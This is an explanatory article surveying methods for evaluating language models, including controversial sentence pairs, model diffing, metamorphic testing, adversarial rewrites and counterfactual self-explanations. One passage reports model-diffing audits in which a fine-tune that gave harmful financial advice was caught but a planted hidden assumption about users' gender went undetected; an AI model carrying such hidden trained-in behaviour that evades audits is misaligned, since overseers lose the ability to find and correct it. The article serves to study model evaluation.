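### Probability as a measure of fluency

In the first example, GPT-2's perplexity per word is about 95 for the original sentence and 92 for the altered one. A filter that relied on GPT-2 would therefore treat the normal original sentence and the ungrammatical altered one as equally fluent. Both sentences have eight words, so length can't explain the failure.

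Despite this result, probability can still help screen ordinary text, since all nine models predicted people's choices better than chance on random pairs. Problems arise when a search relies on the probability, as with the texts that Kalikman and colleagues repaired by minimising perplexity.

The third example shows another difference between probability and fluency. "This is why I will never kiss boys" is good English. People probably rejected it because they expect to hear the other sentence more often, and the instructions told them to consider how common the situation is. Their choices therefore measure likelihood as well as fluency, and the 22% figure would probably be higher if they had judged only whether the sentences sounded natural.

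Golan and colleagues also found that, in the pairs built for these models, GPT-2 overrated sentences with barely related words relative to human judgements, while ELECTRA overrated sentences with closely related words. These opposite errors help explain why a search can find sentences on which the two models disagree.

The formula for computing a sentence's probability matters too. GPT-2 scores a sentence from left to right, one token at a time. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA use words on both sides of a gap, so they can score a sentence in more than one way. A common shortcut hides one token at a time, computes its probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms. Golan and colleagues instead hid the whole sentence, revealed the words in random order, and averaged the total log probability over 100 orders.

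They then built controversial pairs from two copies of the same model, each scored with a different formula, and showed them to 30 new participants. These are the log-probabilities from BERT for one pair:

| Sentence | Shortcut | Random orders | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I found so many in things and called. | −55.14 | −55.89 | 30 |
| Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone. | −22.84 | −162.31 | 0 |

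The shortcut fails because BERT splits long, rare words into several tokens. When all but one of a word's tokens are visible, the hidden one is easy to guess, so the word gets a high score even if it fits the sentence badly. On random real sentences, the shortcut predicted people's choices at least as well as the other formula, so an evaluation on ordinary text would not have exposed the flaw.

### Whether newer models do better

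Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with current models. GPT-2 came first among nine models that are now old, and its rank is hard to interpret because the models differed in training data as well as design. Golan and colleagues suggest that better next-word prediction might close the gap between models and people, but that a model might also have to learn other tasks, such as representing the world and other agents.

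Evidence from hand-written sentences is mixed. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) compared sentences with closely matched counterparts. The lower the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its counterpart, the less likely people were to accept the sentence as grammatical. Surprisal (negative log-probability) correlated with human acceptance at −0.74 and −0.67 for two OpenAI models that came after GPT-2.

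Newer models didn't always match human judgments better than older ones, however. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), 126 people compared 500 pairs of sentences for naturalness. Models from the GPT-2 and OLMo 7B families matched their judgments best, ahead of Llama 3 and Mistral. Instruction-tuned versions often did worse than their base models. If that holds more widely, a chat model may be a poor choice for scoring fluency.

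*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) tested whether surprisal rises more for ungrammatical sentences than for sentences with other kinds of violation, as it should if probability reflected grammar in particular. The rise did not reliably distinguish the ungrammatical sentences from the others.

Models can also give an impossible event a higher probability than a possible one when its wording is more closely related to the context. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared possible events described with a word unrelated to the context with impossible events described with a related word. Six small models from the Yi and SmolLM families gave the possible event the higher probability in only 23% to 36% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A search could exploit this by filling an absurd sentence with related words.

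None of these tests used a search, so they can't show how easy it is to find an unnatural sentence that a current model rates highly. The word-replacement procedure needs only sentence probabilities, which open models provide, so someone could repeat the original experiment today.

### Where models agree

The random pairs suggest that ordinary sentences don't distinguish models well. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) found a related pattern in the hidden states of newer models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

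Two models' hidden states can't be compared directly because each model arranges its numbers differently. Saha and colleagues therefore rotated every model's states to bring them as close as possible to a shared average. They then gave the models new six-word sentences and measured how similar the models' rotated states were for each sentence.

The models agreed most on simple everyday scenes, such as someone walking into a living room. They agreed least on technical statements, fragments and web text written for search engines. Of the properties tested, a sentence's log-probability best predicted agreement, with a correlation of 0.19 after accounting for the others. The corresponding correlation was 0.14 for how easily people could picture the sentence and only 0.04 for word frequency.

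A correlation of 0.19 is weak, since it accounts for less than 4% of the remaining variation. The models agree somewhat more on predictable sentences on average, but many sentences don't follow the pattern. Similar hidden states also don't guarantee that two models would rank a pair of sentences the same way.

Agreement between models isn't evidence that they agree with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that 18 models and human readers picked out of documents. In a typical document, each model or reader picked 14 of 70 sentences. Two models shared 8.7 picks, and two readers shared 4.1. Much of this overlap reflects the sentences' positions in the document. After subtracting the overlap expected from position and length, agreement was 0.093 for the typical pair of models and 0.040 for readers.

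The smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did. But if larger models increasingly make the same choices, controversial pairs will reveal fewer of their mistakes. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that finding failures common to all models would take a different procedure.

### Comparing two models by their outputs

The closest recent successor to controversial pairs compares whole replies. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) select the instructions on which two models' replies differ most, and people then judge the replies. The method combines these judgments using the Elo system from chess. With eight models, a small number of instructions was enough to reproduce the reference ranking. The method saves human effort in the same way as controversial pairs, but it aims to find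 the better model rather than the one whose probabilities are most human-like.

Other methods describe how two models differ without asking people which is better. The simplest produce a single number. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) estimates the KL divergence between two models from a fixed collection of prompts and replies. For each reply, it computes the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Half the variance of these differences approximates the average divergence. If the differences are 1, 3, 1 and 3 nats, the variance is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 nats. This takes little compute because neither model has to generate text, but a single number doesn't show which texts cause the difference.

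Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for texts on which two language models disagree. For each word in about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other material, they recorded an embedding of its context and the probability that each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder then grouped words with similar contexts and similar gaps in probability. The researchers kept the groups with a large, consistent gap and used a language model to describe what the words in each group had in common.

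Average perplexity can obscure differences in what two models predict well. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had nearly identical perplexities (9.86 and 9.80 for the smaller versions), but comparing them produced more groups than any other comparison. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo at commas and semicolons. In another comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 had a much higher perplexity than the base model but was better on 17 of the 26 groups.

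Some of these differences also appeared in text that the models wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig predicted which of two models would use each of eight strings more often, and six of the predictions were correct. But a higher probability for a comma is weak evidence that a reader would notice any difference. The method also depends on the embeddings and on automatic descriptions, some of which the researchers had to correct.

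Looking at the models' replies is closer to what users experience, but one reply from each isn't enough. One participant interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from the other. Another had recruited two people to run the same prompts hundreds of times by hand to find rare behaviour.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of comparison in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. One method asked a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, grouped similar differences and summarised each group. The other fed both sets of replies to a separate model and compared how often its latents were active on each set. The researchers checked the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts.

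They tested both methods on three pairs of models:

| Models compared | What the methods caught | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice (both methods); much shorter replies, 68 tokens instead of 496 (first method only) | Shorter replies (second method) |
| Gemma 2 before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Side effects of training, such as less detailed replies | The assumption about gender |
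| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer release, in 13.9% of replies instead of 0.7% | Unknown, because nobody had planted a difference |

The description of harmful advice was relevant to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but on those it always identified the right model. Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately because a combined score would have ranked this finding low, although it was the most important one.

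They also used KL divergence to find the tokens where two models' predictions differ most. This worked, but most of the differences were in formatting. A choice between a bullet point and a dash can cause a large divergence at one token, while a change in advice may be spread over many tokens.

The gender assumption went undetected because it never appeared in the replies. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it, and Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that are more likely to do so. Random sentence pairs have the same weakness, since ordinary inputs may not expose a real difference. Searching for prompts that maximise the disagreement might work better, but only if the assumption can affect the output at all.

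A researcher with access to a model's internals can look for such differences directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the features two models have learned. It presents the method as a first step whose findings need rigorous validation.

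## Testing a model with rewrites that keep or change the meaning

Controversial pairs show which of two models is wrong only after people have judged the sentences. Another kind of test needs only one model and no human judges. A tester gives the model two related inputs and checks whether its outputs are related as they should be. For example, a sentiment classifier should give a film review and its paraphrase the same label. If the labels differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct label.

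### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the model, Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is a relation between the outputs. The model fails if the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ.

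Most relations require equal outputs. If x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) must equal f(x₂). GPT-4 broke this rule when asked whether a description implied that a man was performing. It first answered "neutral", meaning the description left the question open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the implication held.

Other relations require different outputs. If x₂ is x₁ with a key adjective replaced by its antonym, as when "The acting was superb" becomes "The acting was terrible", then f(x₁) must differ from f(x₂).

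A tester needs equality relations to catch oversensitivity, in which the model changes its answer although the meaning is the same, and difference relations to catch undersensitivity, in which the model keeps its answer although the meaning has changed.

### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks. They ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral. The four tasks tested were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence implies another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two entities in a text. Simple programs made the easier changes, such as adding typing errors, and Hermes 2 wrote the more complex rewrites, including those used to test Hermes 2.

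The models failed 18% of about 560,000 tests. GPT-4 failed least often, at 14%, and Hermes 2 most often, at 21%. The relation made a much larger difference:

| Change to the input | Required outputs | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Equal | 17% |
| Synonyms | Equal | 19% |
| Antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |
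| Two entities swapped, where the relation between them has a direction | Opposite relations | 80% |

In the top row, the baseline, one test in ten failed even though the input stayed the same. This happened either because the model's answers vary from run to run or because the program that compares them makes mistakes. Paraphrasing therefore added only about 7 percentage points to the failure rate.

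Randomness also affected the other tests. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times each. Only 28% failed all ten times, and more than a third failed five times or fewer.

The datasets had labels, so the researchers could also count the wrong answers the relations missed. The answer to the original input was wrong in about 37% of tests, but the relation failed in only about a quarter of those. A model that misunderstands a passage will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was correct and the relation still failed. These are the most useful cases, because an ordinary labelled test would have missed them.

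Many of the failures were false alarms. The researchers inspected more than 900 by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a rewrite that changed the text too much or too little. One typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Comparing free-form answers caused other false alarms. "Son" and "successor" both correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I, but the program counted them as a contradiction.

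If 62% of all the failures were real errors, the rate of real errors would be about 11% instead of 18%. This is a rough estimate because the inspected sample gave rare and common types of failure equal weight.

### Rewriting whole benchmarks

Oversensitivity also affects the benchmarks people use to choose between models. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote three benchmarks and ran 23 models on the original and rewritten versions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answers are contained in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA has open questions about medical cases.

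Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each benchmark in two ways. For the synonym version, it replaced words with synonyms. For the syntax version, a program analysed the grammar of each sentence and chose a suitable transformation, such as active to passive, which Llama then applied using the original words.

Kostić and colleagues compared the model rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, which is

(pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

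| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new syntax | τ with synonyms | τ with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.98 means that only two or three pairs changed order, while 0.87 means about 16 did. MMLU scores fell most, but the ranking hardly changed because nearly all the models lost a similar amount. On SQuAD, several models started with almost the same score, so small changes reordered them. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th with synonyms.

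Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language, but their rewrites give reason to doubt this. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewrite changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, so the change removed part of what the question tests, and a psychology student might hesitate over the new wording too. Kostić and colleagues told Llama to preserve technical terms, but they report no human check of the rewrites.

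The SQuAD results support this doubt. The rules prevented changes to the answer, and synonym changes did only slightly more damage than syntax changes. Much of the larger gap on MMLU may therefore come from damaged terms in the questions and answer options.

Damaged questions could also help explain the surprising result that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. But a model that already scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%, and it lost 0.9 points. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less than smaller ones.

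Still, independent evidence suggests that swapping in synonyms affects models more than changing the syntax does. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared the probabilities that older models gave to different versions of a sentence. The correlation was 0.79 to 0.93 between active and passive versions, depending on the model, but only 0.27 to 0.56 between versions with synonymous or closely related words. People's ratings were far more consistent across such synonyms, so the wording alone doesn't explain the models' lower correlation.

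### Models that make both errors

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of undersensitivity in a model that answers questions about images. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the model correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical", and when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

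Mudrakarta and colleagues found such changes with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to an answer. It moves gradually from an empty question to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Words such as "how" often contributed a lot, while informative nouns often contributed little. They then replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "copyrights" or "childhood". The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

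That figure needs careful interpretation because many of the new questions make no sense and have no correct answer. The model always had to choose one of the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data, so it had no way to reject a question. A related test avoids this problem. When the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy, so it was evidently getting many answers from the image and a guess about the type of question.

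The same model was also oversensitive. Adding "in not many words" to questions reduced the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. For only 19% of questions did the model answer correctly with each of the three most harmful phrases, although none of the phrases changed what the question asked. Phrases made of words that the model mostly ignored, such as "tell me", reduced accuracy much less.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, found the same combination in three models that grade school essays. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the three models' scores by 10%, 2% and 3%, and about half of the changed scores went up. When they deleted a quarter of the words in the essays, starting with the least influential, a model based on BERT kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human graders.

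Yet a few added words could change a grade greatly. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one model's score for every essay on one topic, by an average of half the scale. Such words were often rare in the training essays and appeared mainly in essays with a particular grade.

Two experts in language testing reviewed samples of the altered essays. They agreed that the shuffled and shortened essays deserved lower scores, and said the added words should lower a score slightly. This evidence is stronger than an automatic test would provide, because people confirmed how the scores should have changed.

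Both studies suggest that the two errors have a common cause. A model that relies on a few words will ignore changes to all the others and overreact when someone adds one of the words it relies on. If the model learns to use more of the text, it can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other, unlike the image classifiers trained to ignore small changes.

### Invariances that two models share

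Rewrites can also reveal whether two models ignore the same changes. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2023) gives the example of two models that detect offensive posts, one for general use and one for children's content. The general model accepts both "This game is a killer, totally blew my mind" and a version with "slayer" instead of "killer". The children's model rejects both. The models disagree about each sentence, but neither changes its answer when the word changes.

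The measurement uses a reference model m₁ and a target model m₂:

1. Choose a type of change, such as replacing words with synonyms or swapping letters inside words.
2. Search for a changed text x′ that keeps m₁'s output probabilities as close as possible to those for the original text x.
3. Give x and x′ to m₂ and check whether its top label stays the same.
4. Repeat for many texts. The share on which m₂'s label stays the same is called Hard-SCoPE.

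A second score, Soft-SCoPE, also compares how the probabilities shift. Suppose the rewrite lowers m₁'s probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.88. The same probability falls from 0.70 to 0.69 in one target model and from 0.95 to 0.60 in another. Both target models keep the label "positive", so both count fully towards Hard-SCoPE. The second counts less towards Soft-SCoPE because its shift is much larger than m₁'s.

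Rawal and Toneva compared BERT with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The two models had similar accuracy on film reviews, at 93% and 89.5%. DistilBERT shared many of BERT's invariances to synonyms but far fewer of its invariances to typing errors. Comparing only accuracy can therefore miss a difference that would matter to anyone processing text with many typing errors.

The scores also depend on which model is the reference. Among five sizes of BERT, larger models kept their labels on rewrites made for small models more reliably than small models did on rewrites made for large ones. A similar pattern appeared when GPT-2 was the reference and the targets were early instruction-following models from OpenAI. Two of those targets had an accuracy of 94% but differed substantially in how many invariances they shared with GPT-2.

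"Shared" may be too strong for this result. A larger model may be more stable under any synonym change, including changes that affect the reference model. A model that gave every text the same label would get a perfect Hard-SCoPE with any reference. To show that two models share specific invariances, a researcher would have to compare these rewrites with similar ones that change the reference model's answer.

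### When the rewrite is at fault

A problem with all these tests is that a changed answer may be correct if the rewrite doesn't keep the meaning. The "slayer" sentence is an example, since calling a game "a killer" is an idiom of praise, while calling it "a slayer" is odd.

Programs that search for adversarial examples usually rely on a second model to prevent this. They accept a rewrite x′ if the tested model F changes its answer and a similarity model S gives the pair a high enough score:

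F(x) ≠ F(x′) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that S can be wrong too. In one example, F classifies whether a sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It correctly labels "Two men are sitting down" as following. An antonym search changes this sentence to "Two women are standing down", which F correctly labels a contradiction. But S rates the two versions as close in meaning, so an automatic attack would record an error by F. Morris calls a rewrite that S misjudges in this way a second-order adversarial example. It is similar to a semantic collision, in which a similarity model gives unrelated sentences a high score.

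To find out how common the problem is, Morris ran two searches with the same similarity models. One used synonyms to fool classifiers, and the other replaced at least three words with antonyms to fool the similarity model. At any threshold, the synonym search succeeded more than twice as often. Morris takes this as a sign that most reported adversarial examples are real errors by the tested model.

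This evidence is indirect because it compares the success of two different searches instead of checking the rewrites. Requiring three antonyms makes the second search harder than necessary, since one can be enough to reverse a sentence's meaning. Antonyms can also cancel each other out. One printed rewrite turns "please those who love" into "displease those who hate", which leaves much of the meaning intact.

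Human ratings are more direct. Morris cites an earlier study in which people judged that about 65% of rewrites from two well-known attacks preserved the meaning. Cho and colleagues similarly found that 62% of failures were real, although the two figures measure different things. Both results suggest that a third or more of the failures in a raw count can be false.

A rewrite can also keep the meaning but sound unnatural. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, by Tonni, Faustini and Dras, includes a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism", which a popular attack changed to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which judges sorted an even mix of real and altered reviews with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

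Whether a rewrite needs to sound natural depends on the purpose of the test. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter doesn't care whether it sounds odd, as long as readers understand it. A phishing email has to sound natural, and so do the rewrites in a test that is supposed to predict how a model will treat ordinary users.

### What human checks can establish

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tried to remove bad rewrites automatically. They tested small models that classify film reviews, news articles and software issues. A rewrite had to pass two filters:

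- **Meaning:** a separate model estimates the probability that the original implies the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite implies the original. The lower of the two must exceed 0.08.
- **Fluency:** the logarithm of the text's perplexity under GPT-2 may rise by at most 0.3, which allows an increase of about 35%.

The filters removed most of the rewrites that changed the model's answer. When Chen and Besenk deleted the most influential word from film reviews, DistilBERT changed its answer 17.57% of the time. Only 1.71% of the rewrites both changed the answer and passed the filters.

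They then asked people to judge 383 pairs of texts. The judges found that 94.7% of the rewrites that passed the meaning filter kept the correct label. This result is the best evidence so far that automatic filtering can produce mostly valid rewrites. The fluency filter did worse, since about a quarter of the texts that passed it didn't seem fluent to people.

The filters also rejected many good rewrites. The judges found that about 60% of the rewrites that failed the meaning filter had kept the correct label. The drop from 17.57% to 1.71% therefore doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the apparent failures were false alarms.

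Even a precision of 94.7% may be too low, because real failures are rare. With Chen and Besenk's most effective method, only 4.63% of rewrites changed the answer and passed both filters. If about 5% of accepted rewrites change the correct label, a model that answers them all correctly would still appear to fail on about 5% of them. One of Chen and Besenk's examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a sentiment classifier would arguably be right to switch from positive to negative.

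Human judges should therefore check the failures, as Cho and colleagues did, not just a sample of all rewrites. This takes less work than labelling a whole dataset, because most tests produce no failure.

### Training a model to be consistent

If a model's answers depend on the phrasing, one remedy is to train it on several phrasings of each task. Consistency training also penalises the model when its output distributions differ between phrasings. Sadrieh (2026) tested one such method, PPCL, on two Llama and two Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. PPCL's penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence.

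On the Llama models, PPCL gave the most consistent outputs of any method on new examples that used the tasks and phrasings from training. It lost this advantage on new tasks with new phrasings. On the Qwen models, PPCL wasn't the most consistent method even with the training tasks and phrasings.

The test changed the tasks and the phrasings together, so it can't show which caused the loss. On new tasks, PPCL gave the best overall results with Llama 3.1 8B, but with both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single phrasing. The result applies to one method, and other forms of consistency training might generalise better.

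Simply mixing many phrasings into the training data gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it didn't reliably make answers more consistent. Sadrieh found that 54% of the variation in a single example's results came from the particular combination of phrasing and example. No phrasing was best for every example, so choosing a better one wouldn't solve the problem.

Sadrieh's own methods change the training updates. Each phrasing produces its own gradient, and for 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs. For each parameter, the methods keep only the gradients whose sign matches the majority. On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation across phrasings, even on new tasks. The benefit disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

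More consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Sadrieh examined six difficult examples and found that one of the new methods gave the same answer to every phrasing in four of them. In one of the four, every answer was wrong. A paraphrase test would count that example as a success, so it can't replace a test of accuracy. It also can't show whether the training has made a model ignore changes that matter. Testing for that would require pairs of texts with different meanings.

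## Asking a model for the smallest edit that changes its answer

The rewrites in metamorphic tests come from word lists, programs or other models. A tester can instead ask the model under test to revise a text so that the model's answer would change. This takes one extra prompt and no gradients, and the result is usually fluent because a language model wrote it. The edit can also serve as an explanation. If a model rejects a loan application and then rewrites it with a higher income, the applicant learns what to change, provided the model would accept the new version.

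### Predict, edit, predict again

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed a check with three steps:

1. Give the model a text and record its answer.
2. Name a different answer and ask the model to revise the text so that it would give that answer.
3. Give the revised text to the model in a new chat and record its answer.

An edit is valid if step 3 produces the answer named in step 2. Validity depends only on whether the model is consistent, so an edit can be valid even if both answers are wrong. Minimality is how little the edit changes the text. The usual measure is edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and replacements) divided by the length of the longer text.

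In one example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B read a word problem about a box on a scale. Jelly beans bring the weight to 2 pounds, brownies triple it, more jelly beans add 2 pounds, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and in a new chat the model answered 26.

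The edit is tiny but invalid. Changing the first weight to 3.5 pounds would have been a valid edit of the same size, since (3 × 3.5 + 2) × 2 = 25.

### Leaving the first answer in the context

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. They ran step 3 both in a new chat and in the original one, where the model could still see its first answer and the request for an edit. These are the shares of valid edits for two of the models:

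| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, new chat | Llama 3.3 70B, same chat | Mistral Small 24B, new chat | Mistral Small 24B, same chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about a person | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| Income above or below $50,000 | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 82% | 100% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Maths word problems | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |
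| Whether one sentence implies another | 87% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

The jump in the maths problems probably occurs because the model can copy the target number from the request. But the earlier context made Llama's edits less valid on four of the six tasks, perhaps because the model sometimes repeated its first answer. The effect varies so much in size and direction that a researcher can't correct for it afterwards. A user who asks in the same chat whether an edit would work learns little from the reply.

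Maths is also a harder test than the others because the edit must lead to one particular number. When there are only two labels, almost any large change in the right direction is enough.

Many valid edits were large. Gemma 2 27B produced valid edits for 99% of film reviews, but their average edit distance was 72%. An edit that large is practically a new review, so it helps little in showing what mattered in the original.

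### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

Edit distance measures how much a model changed a text, but not how much it needed to change. Ordinary text has too many possible versions for anyone to find the smallest edit that would have worked. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features. For example, they described a house by its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which gives 1,600 possible houses. They asked each model about each of these houses, to see whether it would judge the price to be more than $1.5 million, so they could look up the nearest house that would have changed the answer.

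They measured distance with Gower's formula, which averages the changes in the p features after dividing each by that feature's range:

d = (1/p) · Σ |change in feature| / (range of feature)

Suppose a model prices a house with 3,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors below the threshold. Suppose also that the smallest edit that would change its answer is to raise the area to 5,000 square feet. Areas in the dataset range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so this edit has a distance of (2,000/9,500)/4, or 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess distance is 0.64 − 0.05, or 0.59.

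The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. One prompt simply asked for a revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained the formula. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Dataset | Request | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Edits that were exactly minimal |
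|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any edit | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

With the first prompt, the models often made extreme edits. When o3 had to raise a house's price above the threshold, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. With the second prompt, they usually changed too little. If their guesses about the threshold had been equally likely to fall on either side of it, about half the edits would have worked.

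The low excess distances in the "smallest edit" rows are less impressive than they look because they cover only the valid edits, and a very small edit tends to be valid only when the original was already close to the threshold.

### Model size, prompting and human evidence

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, returned to ordinary text. They compared ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may imply the other. People had already marked the words in these texts that justify the correct label, so the researchers could also measure what share of a model's changes fell on those words.

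One of their examples is the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." A model revised it to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", which changes or removes seven of the original words. If readers had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage", five of the seven changes would fall on marked words, giving a score of 0.71. Another revision changes only "dull", "predictable" and "failed" and would score 1. Both revisions switched the model's label to positive.

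The next table compares the smallest and largest models in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting.

| Task | Models | Valid edits | Changes on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama, 1B to 70B | 4% → 89% | 33% → 50% |
| Film reviews | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B | 12% → 87% | 30% → 58% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama, 1B to 70B | 20% → 88% | 26% → 51% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B | 51% → 94% | 34% → 50% |

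Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size adds about 12 percentage points to validity. Most of that gain comes at smaller sizes, and on film reviews Llama did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 70 billion. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons within the same model family and the smaller one in 5, although they write that smaller models tended to produce more valid edits.

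The scores for marked words are harder to interpret. Random changes would score, on average, the share of the text that people had marked. If people mark a smaller share of a long review than of a short sentence, a score of 50% is more impressive for the review. A model may also rely on words that people consider irrelevant, and an edit that faithfully reflects this would score badly.

Keeping the first answer in view while the model wrote the edit gave the highest share of valid edits among the three ways of prompting. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 65% of these edits were valid, compared with 62% for the plain prompt. Context can therefore help the model write the edit, but it contaminates the test in step 3.

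The remaining prompt asked the model to list the decisive words first and then change only those. This usually gave smaller edits with more changes on marked words. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the edits less faithful, but in their full results 63% of edits were valid, slightly more than with the plain prompt. The share of valid edits clearly fell only for some models, such as Qwen 72B, which went from 94% to 83% on film reviews.

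### Edits found by testing candidates

In the three-step protocol, the model has to produce the right edit without testing it, whereas an outside search can test each candidate on the model and reject those that fail. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, no model found the smallest valid edit more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Searching the full list of a model's answers always finds it, if there is one, but building the list takes up to 1,936 runs of the model per dataset.

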